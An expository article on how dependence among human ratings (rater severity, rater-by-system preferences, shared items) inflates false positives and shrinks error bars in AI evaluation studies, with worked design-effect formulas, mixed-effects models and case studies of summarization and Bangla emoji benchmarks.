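# Dependence among human ratings and its effect on error bars in AI evaluation

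## Why many ratings from one person are not independent evidence

Researchers and companies often compare AI systems by asking people to judge their outputs. In such a human rating study, a system is a model or program being compared, and an item is an input it works on, such as a prompt, a sentence or a source document. A rater is a person who scores or ranks the outputs. The researchers average the scores for each system and put an error bar around each average, or around the difference between two averages, to show how far chance alone might have moved it.

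A typical example is an experiment in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021), in which 60 crowdsourced raters each scored 25 summaries for coherence on a scale from 1 to 7. The summaries covered 100 news articles, with four summaries by programs and one reference summary for each article. The experiment produced 1,500 scores, but they came from only 60 people and concerned only 100 articles, so it is not obvious how much evidence they provide. The usual formula for an error bar uses only the number of ratings and their spread, so it does not account for how few people or articles there were.

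### The usual error bar

The standard error of an estimate is how far the estimate would typically be from the value it estimates if the study were repeated many times. For an average of n ratings, the textbook formula is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

The formula is correct if the ratings are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every rating is drawn from the same distribution, and knowing the error in one rating doesn't help predict the errors in the others. Repeated throws of a die, for example, are i.i.d.

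Independence matters because of how variances add. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus a covariance for every ordered pair of different terms, and a covariance is positive when two terms tend to err in the same direction. If ratings are independent, every covariance is zero, so the sum of n ratings with variance σ² each has variance nσ², and their average has variance σ²/n. The standard error is the square root of this, σ/√n, which is estimated by s/√n because σ is unknown.

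Averaging does not remove an error that all of a rater's ratings share. If a rater marks everything half a point too low, averaging a hundred of their ratings still leaves the half-point error. Singmann and Kellen warn in an introduction to mixed models that standard statistical procedures are usually robust to some violations of their assumptions, such as non-normal data, but not to violations of independence.

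### Where the dependence comes from

Ratings that share a source of error form a cluster, and one rating usually belongs to several clusters at once.

The most familiar source of this dependence is rater severity, a rater's stable tendency to score everything high or low. In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) looked for it in 6,312 ratings from OpenAI's research on summarization, made by 15 trained raters who gave about 420 ratings each. Three raters were consistently lenient, and three others were mostly severe. When the analysis adjusted for the raters' habits, two models trained on human feedback overtook the system with the best raw average. This new ranking calls for some caution because the adjusted scores may not be on a common scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish could not estimate a single statistical model for all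 the systems, so they fitted one to each system separately. The differences in severity do not depend on the ranking.

A rater may also consistently prefer one system. Someone who likes short answers will favour a terse system on item after item, however harsh or lenient they are overall. This stable preference is called a rater-by-system interaction. Steen and Markert's analysis allows raters to differ both in how generous they are and in which system they prefer.

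Other errors come and go within a session. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides the error in a human label into a part that belongs to the item, a stable part that belongs to the rater, and a part that changes with the occasion, for instance through fatigue, distraction or hunger. Tiredness lasts longer than one rating, so the errors in neighbouring ratings tend to be correlated. The order of the outputs can also cause errors. A mediocre output may look good after a poor one, and if all raters see the outputs in the same order, they are all prone to overrating that output.

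Raters who have never met can also make the same error because they judge the same prompt. Chew and colleagues give the example of a sentence about a bird in a cage that can talk, where the grammar leaves open whether the bird or the cage talks. Adding more raters does not resolve that ambiguity. Similarly, if a prompt happens to suit one system, everyone who judges that prompt sees the system do better than it usually does.

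Shared training has a similar effect, as does work in the same batch. Raters who attended the same briefing may have picked up the same odd reading of the instructions. In surveys, Wiggins (1990) notes in *A methodological investigation of non sampling error* that a common training class, common supervision or common coding of the answers may correlate the errors of different interviewers. Survey guidelines from the University of Michigan also list editors and crew leaders as sources of correlated errors.

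A rater may also return for a second task and be recorded as a new person. The analysis will then count one person's habits as agreement between two people. Steen and Markert prevented repeat participation within each task by letting each rater judge only one block of articles.

### The design effect

The effect of a shared error depends on the size of the clusters and how similar the ratings within each cluster are. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the correlation between two ratings from the same cluster. If the clusters are raters, ρ is 0 when two ratings by one person are no more alike than ratings by two different people, and 1 when each rater gives every item the same score but different raters give different scores. When severity is the only error that a rater's scores share, ρ is the fraction of the total variance that comes from differences in severity between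 raters.

Suppose that k raters supply m ratings each, so that n = km. Every rating has variance σ², two ratings by the same rater have covariance ρσ², and ratings by different raters have covariance zero. The n variances contribute nσ² to the variance of the sum, as before. Each rater's m ratings also form m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the k raters together add n(m − 1) covariances of size ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

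(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance computed as if all ratings were independent. Dividing the number of ratings by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent ratings that would give the same precision.

For 1,000 ratings with a standard deviation of 1 and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.032, regardless of how many people produced the ratings.

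| Raters | Ratings per rater | Design effect | Effective sample size | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.032 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.4 | about 714 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 100 | 10.9 | about 92 | 0.104 |

When ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the usual error bar is a little too short with 200 raters. With ten, it is less than a third as long as it should be, and an interval that should contain the true value in 95 per cent of repetitions would contain it in about 45 per cent. Such a small correlation has this effect because it applies to many pairs of ratings. Ten raters with 100 ratings each produce 99,000 ordered pairs of ratings by the same person, compared with only 1,000 individual variances.

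Collecting more ratings from the same ten people barely reduces the standard error. The variance of the average can also be written as σ²[ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/n], and extra ratings from the same people don't change the ρ/k term, where k is the number of raters. If each of the ten gives 200 ratings instead of 100, the standard error falls from 0.104 to 0.102, and it can't fall below 0.1 however many more ratings they give.

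Uneven workloads raise the design effect further, and they are common where raters choose how much to do. *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects* (Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, 1999) makes the same assumptions about variances and covariances but lets the clusters differ in size. When all ratings carry equal weight, its result implies that m should be the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total number of ratings, which is larger than the average workload. Suppose one of the ten raters supplies 550 of the 1,000 ratings and the other nine supply 50 each. The average workload is still 100, but m is 325. The design effect rises to 33.4, and the 1,000 ratings provide about as much information as 30 independent ones.

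These ideas come from survey sampling. Interviewing many people in a few villages is cheaper than travelling to a new place for every interview, but neighbours tend to resemble each other. The statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965, according to a handbook chapter from the UN Statistics Division. *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (Kish, Groves and Krotki, 1976) computed design effects for eight surveys in five countries. Maurice Kendall's foreword derives the formula in a few lines and gives 0 to 0.2 as the range of intraclass correlations to expect in practice.

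Kish and colleagues advise against reusing one study's design effect in another, because it changes with cluster size. They call the intraclass correlation, ρ, more "portable". In one of their examples, a survey with 50 people per cluster and a correlation of 0.10 has a design effect of 5.9, while a subgroup one tenth as large has a design effect of only about 1.5. The same advice applies to rating studies. A pilot in which each rater judges ten outputs can provide a value of ρ for planning, but its design effect will be far too small for a main study in which each rater judges 500.

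Kish had already applied the idea to interviewers in 1962, in two studies whose results Wiggins reproduces. In the study with 20 interviewers and 462 respondents, the correlation ρ between answers given to the same interviewer ranged from 0 to 0.07 across 46 variables. In the other, with 9 interviewers and 489 respondents, it ranged from 0 to 0.05 across 48 variables. These correlations are small, but each interviewer in the second study spoke to about 54 people, and at that workload a correlation of 0.05 multiplies the variance of an average by about 3.7. There is no reason to expect ρ to be as small for raters, because a rater's own opinion is the measurement, while an interviewer mostly records someone else's answer.

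### Comparing two systems

Rating studies seldom care about one system's average for its own sake. They compare systems, and in a comparison some shared errors drop out. To see which ones, write a rating as a sum:

rating = overall mean + system + item + rater + (rater × item) + (rater × system) + (item × system) + residual

The study is meant to measure the system part. The item part is positive for items on which all outputs score well, and the rater part reflects the rater's severity. The rater-by-item part covers a rater's liking for certain items, such as requests for poems, whichever system answers them. The rater-by-system part is a rater's taste for one system, and the item-by-system part reflects that some prompts suit one system better than another. The residual contains everything else, including passing lapses of attention.

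When the same rater scores systems A and B on the same item, the overall mean, the item part, the rater part and the rater-by-item part are identical in both scores, so they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. A harsh rater who gives A a 3 and B a 4 reports the same difference as a mild rater who gives them 5 and 6. The rater-by-system part differs between the two scores, so it remains. If the mild rater also favors B by half a point, that rater's difference averages 1.5 instead of 1, however many items they rate, because the preference affects every item.

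Kish's interviewers showed the same pattern. They clearly affected overall averages, but by Wiggins's account their effect was close to zero when Kish compared the averages of two subgroups of respondents. This is expected if each interviewer shifted both subgroups' answers by about the same amount.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, analyze this dependence in psychology experiments where participants respond to targets, such as words or faces, under two conditions. In AI evaluation, participants correspond to raters, targets to items and conditions to systems. The paper classifies designs by whether each pair of factors is crossed or nested. Raters and items are crossed when several raters judge the same items, and items are nested within raters when each rater judges items that nobody else does.

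Consider the fully crossed case, in which n_r raters each judge both systems on all n_p items. Let σ²_sr be the variance of the rater-by-system part, σ²_sp that of the item-by-system part (p for prompt) and σ²_e that of the residual. The difference between the two systems' averages then has variance

2(σ²_sr/n_r + σ²_sp/n_p + σ²_e/(n_p n_r))

The formula has a factor of 2 because each system has its own set of deviations. Judd and colleagues reach the same structure, but they code the two conditions as +1 and −1, so their participant-by-condition variance is half of σ²_sr. The formula does not include rater severity, but it does include the rater-by-system variance, which is divided only by the number of raters. Adding items can make the other two terms negligible, but it does not reduce 2σ²_sr/n_r.

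Some invented but unremarkable values show the size of the problem. Let σ²_sr be 0.05, σ²_sp 0.20 and σ²_e 0.60.

| Raters | Items | Total ratings | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.144 |
| 50 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.079 |

Having the same five raters rate ten times as many items cuts the standard error by about a tenth, while having ten times as many raters rate the original items cuts it by half. Both larger studies collect the same number of ratings, and an analyst who treated the 5,000 paired differences in either one as independent would report a standard error of about 0.018.

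Adding raters also stops helping at some point if the number of rated items stays fixed. Judd and colleagues plot power, the chance that a test detects a difference that exists, for experiments with 8 or 32 targets and 4 to 4,096 participants, where each target appears in only one condition. Power rises with the number of participants, then levels off at a ceiling that depends on the size of the difference, the number of targets and how much the targets vary. Power is limited in the same way in a study with thousands of raters and eight prompts.

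Severity cancels only if the same people judge both systems. Suppose five raters judge system A, five others judge system B, and severity has a variance of 0.15. The raters alone contribute 2(0.15 + 0.05)/5 to the variance of the difference, so its standard error is at least 0.28. If all ten had judged both systems, the raters would have contributed a standard error of 0.10. Wiggins quotes an example from the statistician W. Edwards Deming. If one interviewer covers one zone of a city and a second covers another, nobody can tell a difference between the zones from a difference between the interviewers. Deming suspected that more than one sociological explanation had come from this confusion.

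Nesting items within raters is less harmful, and it can even help when the goal is only to compare systems. If each of 50 raters judges both systems on a separate set of 100 items, the study covers 5,000 items instead of 100, and the standard error in the example drops from 0.079 to 0.048. With five raters and 1,000 separate items each, it stays at 0.143 because the rater term is unchanged. However, nesting makes it hard to learn about individual raters, because one who gives low scores may be severe or may have drawn difficult items. Interviewer research faces a similar ambiguity. *How Much of Interviewer Variance Is Really Nonresponse Error Variance?* raises the possibility that answers within one interviewer's workload are similar partly because interviewers differ in whom they fail to reach.

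### Which raters and which items the conclusion is about

The variance formula treats both raters and items as random factors, meaning samples from a wider population. If a conclusion concerns only the five people who took part, raters are a fixed factor. Their tastes are then part of the result, and the rater term disappears from the formula. Researchers disagree about when it is legitimate to treat raters as fixed, but a conclusion about those five people is much narrower than "people prefer system B".

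The best-known warning on this point came from the psychologist Herbert Clark in 1973 and concerned items, such as the words in a memory experiment. In a typical experiment of this kind, the researcher averages each participant's score over a list of words and then tests the difference between conditions across participants. The test shows whether the difference would probably recur with new participants and the same words. It can't show whether the difference would recur with new words, because averaging removes the variation between words. Clark made this criticism under the name "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". It changed how researchers on language and memory analysed their data over the following decades, though many misunderstood it, according to Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*.

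Judd and colleagues report that the habit persists elsewhere in psychology, and they suspect that it causes many failed replications. They recommend a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the difference between conditions while letting participants and targets vary at random. The model has to match the design, however. They have seen published analyses in which all participants responded to the same targets but the researchers specified the model as if each participant had a separate set. That amounts to ignoring the variation among targets, the mistake Clark described.

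## Rating machine-written summaries: how false positives arise

Before running their own rating experiment, Steen and Markert checked how other researchers evaluated summarization programs. They reviewed the 105 papers that presented new systems in the main computational linguistics conferences and journals from 2017 to 2019. Of these, 58 used human raters to compare systems, in 95 separate studies.

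Only 26 of the 95 studies described their design in full, including 6 of the 49 that used crowdsourcing. Most papers gave the number of documents and the number of judgements per summary, but not the number of judges. With 100 summaries and three judgements of each, three people may have judged all of them, or 300 people may have judged one each.

Forty-seven studies included no statistical evaluation. Another 16 used t-tests, which compare the difference between two averages with its standard error, and 18 used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which extends the comparison to several systems. As these studies used them, both methods treat the judgements, or the paired differences between judgements, as independent. This independence holds only if all raters behave alike or nobody judges more than one document.

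### Has reporting improved?

More papers now run significance tests and report how many raters they used. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) found a significance test in 27 of 39 summarization papers with human evaluation. None of the 39 included a power analysis, which calculates how large a study must be to have a good chance of detecting a given difference.

*Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 about systems that write longer texts. Of these, 77 per cent reported the number of raters, compared with 39 per cent (37 of 95) of the studies in Steen and Markert's survey, though the comparison is rough because the two surveys cover different tasks. In the 2026 survey, the median number of raters was three. Only 9 per cent of the papers reported a standard error, a standard deviation or a confidence interval for the human ratings,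 and again none used a power analysis.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting improved steadily until 2022 and then levelled off. Throughout the period, papers gave less detail when people rated a model's outputs than when they built a dataset. The share of text-generation papers using human evaluation also fell, from 51 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2025, according to Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*. Over the same period, language models took over much of the judging. Some of the remaining human studies check those automated judges, so mistakes in the human results can also affect evaluations that rely on the judges.

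### The experiment

In the coherence experiment described earlier, Steen and Markert divided the 100 news articles into 20 blocks of five and assigned three of the 60 raters to each block in advance. Those three raters judged all 25 summaries in their block. Each rater worked on only one block, so no two blocks share a rater or an article.

They used the same design for a second task, repetition, meaning how much a summary repeats itself. They also ran a version of each task in which raters ranked the summaries instead of scoring them, but the analysis below uses the scores.

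Individual raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.22 for coherence and 0.27 for repetition (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The system averages were much more stable. Steen and Markert repeatedly split the judgements into two halves that shared no raters or documents, and the system averages from the two halves had a mean correlation of 0.96 for coherence and 0.95 for repetition. These correlations rest on only five systems, so they don't show that the study could separate two systems of similar quality, and on repetition it often could not.

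### A model that includes raters and documents

To analyse the scores, Steen and Markert used a mixed-effects ordered logit model. For a rater r who scores system s's summary of document d, it has the form

logit P(score ≤ c) = μ_c − (β_s + u_r + u_rs + v_d + v_ds)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a score of c or lower, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of such a score to the probability of a higher one. The μ_c are thresholds between neighbouring scores, and a seven-point scale has six of them. The thresholds can be unevenly spaced, so the step from 6 to 7 need not mean as much as the step from 3 to 4. This is useful for repetition, where most scores were 7.

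β_s is the quality of system s compared with the reference summaries, and it is what the study wants to estimate. The model treats it as a fixed effect, a quantity that would be the same if the study were run again with new people and new articles. The other four terms belong to the particular raters and documents:

- u_r is the rater's general generosity, so a severe rater has a negative value.
- u_rs is the rater's extra liking or dislike for system s.
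- v_d reflects that some documents lead to better summaries from every system.
- v_ds reflects that a document may suit one system better than another.

If the threshold μ_4 and everything in the brackets are 0, the log-odds of a score of 4 or lower are 0 and the probability is 50 per cent. For a better system with β_s = 1, the log-odds fall to −1 and the probability to 27 per cent. With a severe rater, u_r = −1, the probability returns to 50 per cent. If this rater also dislikes the system, with u_rs = −2, it rises to 88 per cent.

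The rater and document terms are random effects. The model treats them as draws from normal distributions with a mean of zero, and fitting the model estimates how widely they vary. The terms u_r and v_d are random intercepts, which shift the baseline for a rater or a document, while u_rs and v_ds are random slopes, which change the effect of moving from one system to another.

### Why the model needs random slopes

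Steen and Markert included slopes on the advice of Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, a paper mainly for researchers who run experiments on language. It introduces the problem with a trial that compares two cat foods over 56 meals, but with only seven cats. Some cats eat more than others whichever food they get, which calls for a random intercept. A cat may also prefer one food, which calls for a random slope. If the manufacturer wants to know which food cats in general prefer, the difference between the foods has to be large compared with the variation in preference between cats.

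A cat's appetite affects both recipes equally, so leaving out an intercept for each cat adds noise and makes a real difference harder to detect. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports an example with automatically scored exam questions, where leaving out an intercept for each question raised the standard error of the difference between two systems from 0.0130 to 0.0157. Leaving out slopes has the opposite effect and is more dangerous, because a few cats with a strong preference can create a difference between the recipes that would disappear with other cats.

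Barr and colleagues simulated experiments with 24 participants and 12 or 24 items, with every item in both conditions, just as every document in a summarization study has a summary from every system. There was no true difference between the conditions, so only 5 per cent of tests should have been significant. Mixed models with only random intercepts gave false positives in 42 to 50 per cent of cases. Maximal models, which include every random intercept and slope that the design allows, gave them in about 6 to 7 per cent. A traditional analysis that ignored items but allowed participants to respond differently to the conditions had an error rate of 14 to 18 per cent, which was still lower than that of mixed models without slopes. Researchers who use a mixed-effects model with random effects for raters and items therefore also need to report which random slopes it included.

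Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) do not accept the advice to use a maximal model every time. They agree that a model with intercepts alone may produce more false positives, but they weigh this against the loss of power that an overly complex model can cause. Maximal models quickly become complex as systems are added. With five systems, each rater has an intercept and four slopes, so the model must estimate 15 variances and covariances for raters and another 15 for documents. If the fitting procedure fails, Barr and colleagues suggest dropping the correlations between intercepts and slopes before dropping the slopes. In their simulations, models without these correlations performed almost as well as the full ones, provided that the p-values came from standard tests.

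### Testing systems that do not differ

No one can count false positives in a real study without knowing which systems truly differ. Steen and Markert therefore generated artificial studies in which they knew the answer:

1. They fitted the ordered logit model to the real scores, which gave them estimates of how much raters and documents vary.
2. They set every β_s to zero, so that all systems were equally good on average. The rater and document effects stayed in, including raters' preferences for particular systems.
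3. They chose a design with 100 documents and three judgements per summary, and varied the total number of raters from 3 to 300 by changing each rater's workload.
4. They drew new raters, documents and scores from the model and tested the resulting data for a difference between systems.
5. They repeated this 2,000 times for each design and counted how often the test reported a difference at the 5 per cent level.

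This count gives the type I error rate, which is how often a test reports a difference when there is none. The rate should have been 5 per cent, but it was about 40 per cent for both coherence and repetition when three raters judged everything. With 60 raters, as in the real experiment, it was about three percentage points too high. It fell to 5 per cent only when 300 raters each judged the summaries of a single document and the analysis averaged the scores for each summary.

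The variance formula for a comparison of two systems explains most of this. The invented variances in the earlier example were 0.05 for raters' preferences between systems, 0.20 for documents that suit one system better, and 0.60 for the residual. If three raters judge two equally good systems on 100 documents, the true standard error of the difference is 0.203. A common analysis averages the three scores for each summary, subtracts one system's average from the other's on every document and runs a t-test on the 100 differences. The t-test estimates the standard error from how much these differences vary between documents, but the raters' preferences shift all 100 by the same amount and so do not add to the variation. The estimated standard error is therefore only 0.089, and nearly 40 per cent of studies produce a false positive.

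With 60 raters in 20 blocks, the preferences differ from block to block and largely average out, so the same calculation gives an error rate of about 7 per cent. The variances used here are not Steen and Markert's estimates, so the close match with their simulation is partly a coincidence. But the calculation shows that fairly mild preferences are enough to inflate the error rate. Averaging the raters' scores before testing doesn't help, although *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) calls a paired test on such averages "near-universal practice in NLP" (natural language processing).

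Steen and Markert found similarly inflated error rates when they repeated the simulation with the approximate randomization test, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The non-normal distribution of scores from 1 to 7 therefore does not explain why the t-test fails. The randomization test repeatedly swaps the two systems' labels at random within each pair of scores and checks how often the difference in the shuffled data is as large as the real one. Swapping the labels separately in each pair assumes that either system could have scored higher in that pair, regardless of the other pairs. If one rater prefers system A, all of that rater's pairs lean towards A together, and shuffling removes this pattern.

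The 40 per cent figure depends on how much raters' preferences vary, which Steen and Markert estimated from their own crowdsourced data on two tasks and one collection of news articles. Experts with shared training might have more similar preferences, and tasks that depend more on taste might produce larger differences. The normal distribution of the simulated preferences is also an assumption. Barr and colleagues drew their variances at random from a wide range and also found large inflation, which provides some independent support. The 40 per cent figure applies to comparisons of equally good systems, and nobody knows how many published comparisons are of that kind, so neither result means that 40 per cent of published differences are false.

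### Two remedies and what they cost

Researchers can handle the dependence by using a mixed-effects model with random slopes or by averaging the ratings until the units they test are independent. In each block of Steen and Markert's experiment, three raters score each system's summaries of five documents, which gives 15 scores per system. Averaging these leaves one score per system in each block. The 20 differences between two systems, one per block, are then independent, so dependence doesn't invalidate a t-test or a randomization test on them.

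The second remedy is simpler, but it only works if researchers plan the blocks before collecting any ratings. On many crowdsourcing platforms, people can take as many tasks as they like. If one rater judges documents from across the collection, their preferences affect ratings in blocks that should be independent, and there may be no way to divide the data into independent groups.

Averaging also leaves few data points. When the same three raters judge everything, there is only one block, so no test is possible. With five blocks, there are 32 ways to swap the labels, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value in a randomization test is 2/32, or 0.0625. That misses the 5 per cent level even if one system wins every block by a wide margin. Reaching it takes at least six blocks, or 18 raters if three different people judge each block.

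In a second simulation, Steen and Markert measured statistical power by keeping the estimated differences between systems instead of setting them to zero. They used 100 documents and three judgements per summary throughout, and varied the number of raters from 3 to 75. Power dropped sharply for both remedies when there were few raters, especially for the averaging method. Steen and Markert warn that the power values are probably too high, because the simulation treats the differences observed in their experiment as the true ones. The comparison between designs is more trustworthy.

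A mixed model can't make up for a lack of raters either. Three raters reveal very little about how much preferences vary in the wider population, however many summaries they judge. There is also less evidence that the model controls its false-positive rate in such small studies. Steen and Markert's false-positive simulation covers only the t-test and the randomization test, and the simulations by Barr and colleagues had 24 participants.

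### One judgement per summary

Almost all the studies in Steen and Markert's survey collected several judgements of each summary. This is standard for building a dataset, where every item needs a reliable label. For comparing systems, however, they found that the same number of judgements is more effective when the study covers more documents and collects only one judgement per summary.

Steen and Markert compared two designs by simulation. In the crossed design, three raters judged the same five documents, as in the real experiment. In the nested design, each rater had five documents that nobody else judged. The nested design had more power at every budget, especially when there were few judgements. Steen and Markert also drew smaller samples of both kinds from their full set of real judgements and checked how closely the system averages matched those of the full study. The nested samples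 were always at least as close as the crossed ones, and usually closer.

This is because researchers can't tell from a second opinion on the same document whether that document happens to suit one system. Suppose 60 raters judge five documents each. The study covers 100 documents with three raters per document, and 300 with one. Switching from three raters to one cuts the variance term for documents that suit one system better to a third, and leaves the other terms unchanged. With the variances used above, the standard error of the difference drops from 0.098 to 0.084. To reach the same precision with three raters per document, the researchers would need more than 80 raters instead of 60. The gain is small when a few people do all the rating, as in the earlier example with five raters.

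In principle, the most powerful design for a given number of judgements would have each rater judge the summaries of just one document. Steen and Markert consider this unrealistic because researchers have to recruit and instruct every new rater. A shortage of items can be another obstacle. In an example from Judd and colleagues, 30 participants give 15 responses each, which requires 15 items in a fully crossed design and 450 in a nested one. If 450 is too many, they suggest splitting the participants into three groups of ten and giving each group its own 15 items, for a total of 45. Steen and Markert's blocks follow the same principle. For summarization, however, new articles are plentiful and programs can summarize them easily, so there is usually little reason to have several people judge the same summary if the only goal is to compare systems.

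## Three raters and 6,960 judgements: when the difference between systems disappears

Steen and Markert found their high false-positive rates in simulated studies where three raters judged everything. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Fardeen Sadab and Adib Sakhawat audit their own benchmark, a real study with the same design. Eight language models each expressed the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis, and three fluent Bangla speakers scored the results for 290 Bangla sentences from 1 to 5. Every rater scored every system on every sentence, which makes 290 × 8 × 3 = 6,960 judgements.

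The best system, Gemma-3-27B, averaged 0.341 points more than the worst, Grok-4-Fast. That gap is far larger than chance would explain under the usual analysis, but no two systems differ significantly once the analysis allows for the raters' different tastes.

### Choosing the error term

Both results come from an analysis of variance, which splits the variation in the scores into parts associated with systems, raters, sentences and their combinations. For each part, it computes a mean square, which is the sum of squared deviations divided by the degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the number of deviations that can vary freely, which is seven for eight systems because the eighth deviation follows from the other seven.

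| Source of variation | Mean square | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 11.85 | 7 |
| Rater-by-system | 20.25 | 14 |
| Residual | 0.64 | 4,046 |

To test whether the systems differ, the analyst divides their mean square by another mean square, the error term, to get a ratio called F. The error term should be about as large as the systems' mean square would be if all the systems were equally good, so that F is close to 1 in that case.

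The variance parts introduced earlier show which error term does this. With n_r raters and n_p sentences, the mean squares have these expected values, where σ²_s is the variance of the systems' true averages:

- Systems: σ²_e + n_r σ²_sp + n_p σ²_sr + n_p n_r σ²_s
- Rater-by-system: σ²_e + n_p σ²_sr
- Residual: σ²_e

If the systems are equally good, σ²_s is zero, but the first line still contains n_p σ²_sr, the variance due to raters' preferences for particular systems multiplied by the number of sentences, 290. The second line also contains this term, but the third does not. The first line has another term for sentences that suit one system, but it hardly matters in these data.

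Sadab and Sakhawat get F(7, 4046) = 18.62 (p < 10⁻¹⁶) when they test the differences between systems against the residual. They get F(7, 14) = 11.85/20.25 = 0.59 (p = 0.76) when they use the rater-by-system mean square instead, because the raters disagreed about the systems more than the systems' averages differed.

The choice of error term also determines the length of the error bars. Each system's average is taken over 290 × 3 = 870 scores, so the standard error of a difference between two systems is √(2 × error term/870). This is 0.038 when the error term is 0.64 and 0.216 when it is 20.25. The gap between the best and worst systems is therefore about nine standard errors in the first case and 1.6 in the second.

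Few researchers would deliberately choose the residual, but Sadab and Sakhawat treat the usual paired test on averaged scores as equivalent to doing so. Strictly, that test uses how much the difference between two systems varies from sentence to sentence. Sadab and Sakhawat's published variance shares imply a standard error of about 0.046 for the paired test, which is still only about a fifth of 0.216.

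In the paired test across sentences, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly, or 13 after correction for multiple tests. When the test was run across raters instead, with three differences per pair of systems rather than 290, none of the 28 pairs differed significantly. All three raters favoured the same system in only five pairs, compared with about seven expected if each rater had chosen by tossing a coin.

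### What a test with three raters can miss

These results don't show that the eight systems are equally good. With the standard error of 0.216, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap between Gemma and Grok runs from about −0.12 to 0.80, so the data are consistent with no difference or a large one.

The pairwise tests had even less power. A t-test on three differences has two degrees of freedom, so the mean difference must be 4.3 standard errors to reach significance. Here that is about 0.93 points on a five-point scale, nearly three times the largest gap in the study. If two systems truly differed by 0.341 points, the test would detect it about 16 per cent of the time. Finding no significant difference in any of the 28 pairs was therefore likely even if some systems differed by moderate amounts.

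### One rater's taste

Sadab and Sakhawat also recomputed the ranking three times, leaving out one rater each time.

| Panel | First place | Rank of Claude-3-Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters | Gemma-3-27B | 3 |
| Without rater 1 | Claude-3-Haiku | 1 |
| Without rater 2 | Gemma-3-27B | 4 |
| Without rater 3 | Mistral-Large | 8 |

They write in their abstract that removing any one rater changes the winner, but their results show this for only two of the three. A new winner is weak evidence because the top two systems were only 0.029 points apart, so almost any change to the data could have swapped them. Claude-3-Haiku's move from first to last is stronger evidence. This check takes minutes and needs no statistical model, but it can only show that a ranking is fragile, not that it is reliable, because if all three raters shared an unusual taste, the ranking would survive every removal.

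Much of the disagreement seems to be about length. The systems averaged between 2.58 and 4.95 emojis per sentence, and this average accounts for 78.7 per cent of the variance between the systems' ratings. One rater gave 0.329 points more for each additional emoji, another gave 0.085 more, and the third gave 0.024 less, which is indistinguishable from no preference.

Multiplying these slopes by the gap of 2.37 emojis between the longest and shortest outputs gives a rough estimate of their effect. Length alone would give the most verbose system an advantage of 0.78 points from the first rater, 0.20 from the second and −0.06 from the third. The average is 0.31, close to the whole spread of the leaderboard, and most of it comes from one rater. The raters' different responses to length thus produce a rater-by-system interaction.

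Sadab and Sakhawat call the preference for length a bias. That may be too harsh, since 17.7 per cent of the Bangla sentences in their corpus carry more than one emotion label, and several emojis may express a mixed feeling better than one. To remove the effect of length, they compared systems only on sentences where both produced the same number of emojis. In these 2,599 comparisons, Gemini-2.0-Flash rose from sixth place to first, winning 60.3 per cent of the time. Their confidence interval of 54.0 to 66.4 per cent is binomial, so it treats the comparisons as independent, but the same three people made all the judgements. The new ranking therefore needs the same caution as the old one.

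The scale may have added to the disagreement. The raters' average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Differences in severity cancel in a crossed design only if severe and lenient raters have equal room to express a preference. A rater who averages 4.35 on a scale that stops at 5 has little room to give a better output a higher score.

### How many raters would be enough?

Generalizability theory, which grew out of educational testing, uses the variances in one study to plan the next. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains it with an investigator who wants to measure how well people write. Their scores depend partly on which essay prompts they get and who marks the essays. Prompts and raters are called facets, which are sets of conditions that the investigator could have drawn differently. A generalizability study estimates how much each facet and each interaction contributes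 to the variance. A decision study then uses these estimates to predict how reliable the scores would be with other combinations of prompts and raters.

In a comparison of AI systems, the systems take the place of the writers. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variance between the systems' averages that reflects true differences:

G = σ²_s / (σ²_s + σ²_sr/n_r + σ²_sp/n_p + σ²_e/(n_p n_r))

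The last three terms also appear in the variance of a difference, where they are multiplied by 2. Rater severity cancels in G too. G lies between 0 and 1 and is roughly the correlation to expect between the systems' averages in two such studies with different raters and sentences.

For the emoji benchmark, Sadab and Sakhawat obtain G = 0.336, well below the conventional threshold of 0.8. Rating more sentences would barely raise G. The mean squares give a rater-by-system variance of (20.25 − 0.64)/290, or about 0.068. Dividing this by three raters adds 0.023 to the denominator of G, while the sentence and residual terms together add 0.001. Infinitely many sentences would remove only the 0.001 and raise G to about 0.35.

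More raters would help even without more judgements. If 30 people each scored all eight systems on a different set of 29 sentences, the study would still produce 6,960 judgements. With the same variances, the standard error of the difference between two systems would be about 0.08 instead of 0.216.

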